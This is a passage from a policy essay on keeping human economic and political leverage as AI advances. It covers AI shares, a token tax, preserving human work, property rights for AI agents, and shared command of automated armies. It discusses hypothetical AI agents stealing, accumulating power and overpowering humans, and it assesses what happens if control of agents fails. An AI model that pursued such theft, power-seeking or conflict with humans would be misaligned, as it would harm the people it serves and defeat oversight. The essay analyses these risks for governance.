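| What the other owners arrange | Yearly dividend per person | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| A law cancels the fund's shares | Nothing | Nobody; each remaining owner's stake grows by a quarter |
| A law sends half the fund's income to the security forces | $2,000 | Nobody |
| The dividend stays fixed while profits grow tenfold | $4,000 instead of $40,000 | Nobody |
| The companies double the number of shares and give the new ones to their managers | $2,000 | Every owner who gets no new shares |

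Citizens could sue over the first two, but the court would need someone to enforce its judgment against the people who controlled the machines. The freeze might even be legal. Only the last method would harm other powerful owners, who would probably fight it. A better founding law would therefore tie the dividend to what every other shareholder receives. The companies could then reduce it only by paying themselves less too, and a legislature would have no separate figure to freeze.

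This design would still not stop the owners from cancelling the shares outright. One large public fund is a single entry in the share register, and everyone can see that it belongs to humans.

### Shares in people's own names

Individual accounts would spread ownership among millions of holders. A 2025 US law provides 1,000 dollars for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track the stock market. At 7 per cent a year, this would grow to about 3,400 dollars by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on.

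People who need money may also sell their claims. Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Many sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry soon belonged to a few rich men. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people could then neither use the asset in an emergency nor move it out of a government's reach.

Named accounts alone don't make confiscation very difficult. Argentina nationalised its private pension funds in 2008, and Hungary did much the same two years later by threatening people who stayed in private funds with the loss of future state pension rights. In both countries, millions of account holders could vote in elections but couldn't stop this. Shares still give people more than a promise of cash does, because they can vote the shares or borrow against them as long as the law holds.

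### A tax on AI use

Most countries have no large AI company in which to take shares. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would let these countries tax AI where it is used. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. If someone in Greece paid 100 euros for an AI tutor and the tax rate was 10 per cent, the Greek government would get 10 euros, even if the model ran in another country. Business purchases and small AI companies would be exempt.

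Companies could evade the tax by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers, which run the computers, check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge the average for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The first two methods don't work reliably yet, and a company that runs a model on its own computers would avoid the cloud provider's check. Evasion would harm only the treasury and the people it supports, so no powerful group would have an obvious reason to defend the tax.

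As of 2026, this is a research proposal. Countries that adopted it might face retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues reply that a group as large as the European Union could resist such pressure.

A harder problem is that the tax falls on what people buy. Suppose humans buy AI services worth 80 in an economy of 100, so a 10 per cent tax raises 8, or 8 per cent of the economy. Later they buy 100 in an economy of 10,000, where AI agents and their firms do nearly all the buying. The tax then raises 10, or 0.1 per cent of the economy. Irwin and colleagues accept this limit. They intend the tax for a period when machines do much of the work but people are still the main consumers, and they think governments would have to tax AI capital itself if that period ended.

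They also give conflicting advice about timing. They want governments to pass the tax while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens, but they also suggest not charging it until AI profits reach transformative levels, to calm fears about innovation. By then the companies may be strong enough to block it. A government could pass the law early and set the profit level at which the tax takes effect, but a later government could still repeal it.

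### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine want to preserve the need for people, so that governments and companies still have a selfish reason to look after them. In the short term, they would build AI that makes workers better at their jobs instead of replacing them. In the long term, they would give everyone AI systems that answer to that person alone. They would also develop defences against AI disasters, partly because fear of such disasters strengthens calls to put AI under central control.

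Keeping human work valuable would, if it worked, need less enforcement than any of the other arrangements, because an employer who mistreated useful people would lose their work. But Drago and Laine explain why it may not last. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's job better for 10,000 dollars a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty then loses to a competitor that doesn't, and eventually human involvement makes the results worse.

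Some hope that judgement over long projects, taste and local knowledge will remain human strengths. These could keep people earning for a while, but companies are working hard to automate them too. Personal AI systems might provide income for longer, although a person with one would have little to offer in competition with someone who could afford ten thousand.

Governments have done more to prepare for job losses than to prevent them. California's governor signed an order in May 2026 to help workers and businesses cope with disruption, and one of the September laws requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Neither measure requires companies to choose technology that keeps people employed.

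### A stake in the law or a seat among the powerful

These proposals conflict over what AI agents should be allowed to own. The private rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give agents a reason to keep the peace, but would also let them grow rich enough to influence governments and buy armed force. Keeping agents as property avoids that risk, but then human safety depends on controlling the agents or having trained them to care about people. If both fail, the agents would have no savings or contracts to lose in a conflict.

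A cap on what agents may own weakens the deterrent against theft. Suppose an agent could steal $1 million with a one in ten chance of being caught. It would have to risk losing $9 million before honesty paid better. At a one in a hundred chance, it would have to risk $99 million. The harder agents are to catch, the more they must have to lose, and an agent with that much wealth is already powerful.

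This disagreement is partly about what people want to protect. Assadi's middle estimates of the risk of human extinction or enslavement are 7.5 per cent with AI property rights and 15 per cent without. If either outcome means losing everything, humans who owned all wealth without AI rights could expect to keep 85 per cent of it on average. With AI rights, they would need to own 92 per cent to do as well, or about 9 per cent if the rights also made the economy ten times larger. Someone who mainly wants humans to survive would accept the rights whatever share humans kept. But the estimates are one man's guesses, and anyone who thinks rich agents would be more dangerous than poor ones will reach the opposite conclusion.

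Law-following AI is meant to avoid the choice by giving agents duties without rights. At the 2025 workshop, several participants thought this was unworkable, because a fair hearing might require a right to a lawyer or an appeal. Such rights would be much narrower than a right to own companies. The workshop's report describes property rights for AI agents as an alternative if developers don't make agents law-following in time. Waiting for control to fail before offering these rights would be risky, because the offer would no longer show good faith.

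A cautious government could begin by giving agents small accounts that let them make contracts and pay damages, while keeping them out of politics and away from weapons. This would show whether agents honour bargains while they have little wealth, but not how they would behave once they could win a fight against humans.

### What can't wait

Several arrangements rely on bargaining power that humans hold in 2026 and may not keep.

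| Arrangement | What humans can use now | Why delay makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared command of force | Soldiers and officials can still refuse orders | Whoever controls an automated army can reject new limits |
| Law-following government agents | Governments choose which systems to buy | Agencies may come to depend on systems that obey anyone in charge |
| Public shares in AI companies | The companies need land, power and permits | A fifth of a company worth 1 trillion dollars costs 200 billion; at 50 trillion it costs 10 trillion |
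| Token tax | People are still the main consumers | Companies gain influence and people's share of spending falls |
| Limited rights for AI agents | Humans could refuse, so a grant shows good faith | The agents may no longer need anything from humans |

Tax rates and the size of a dividend can be decided later, as long as the people who receive the money can still vote to change them. But a mistake in giving rights to AI agents would be hard to undo, because humans who tried to take property back from agents that had grown rich would start the conflict that the rights were meant to prevent.

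The bans in American states carry a similar risk in the other direction because they have no expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. AI is changing fast enough that a limit shorter than ten years would make more sense.

Shared command of armed force is the most urgent arrangement, because a group that controlled an automated army could cancel the shares, the tax and the elections. It also depends least on deciding what AI agents should own.
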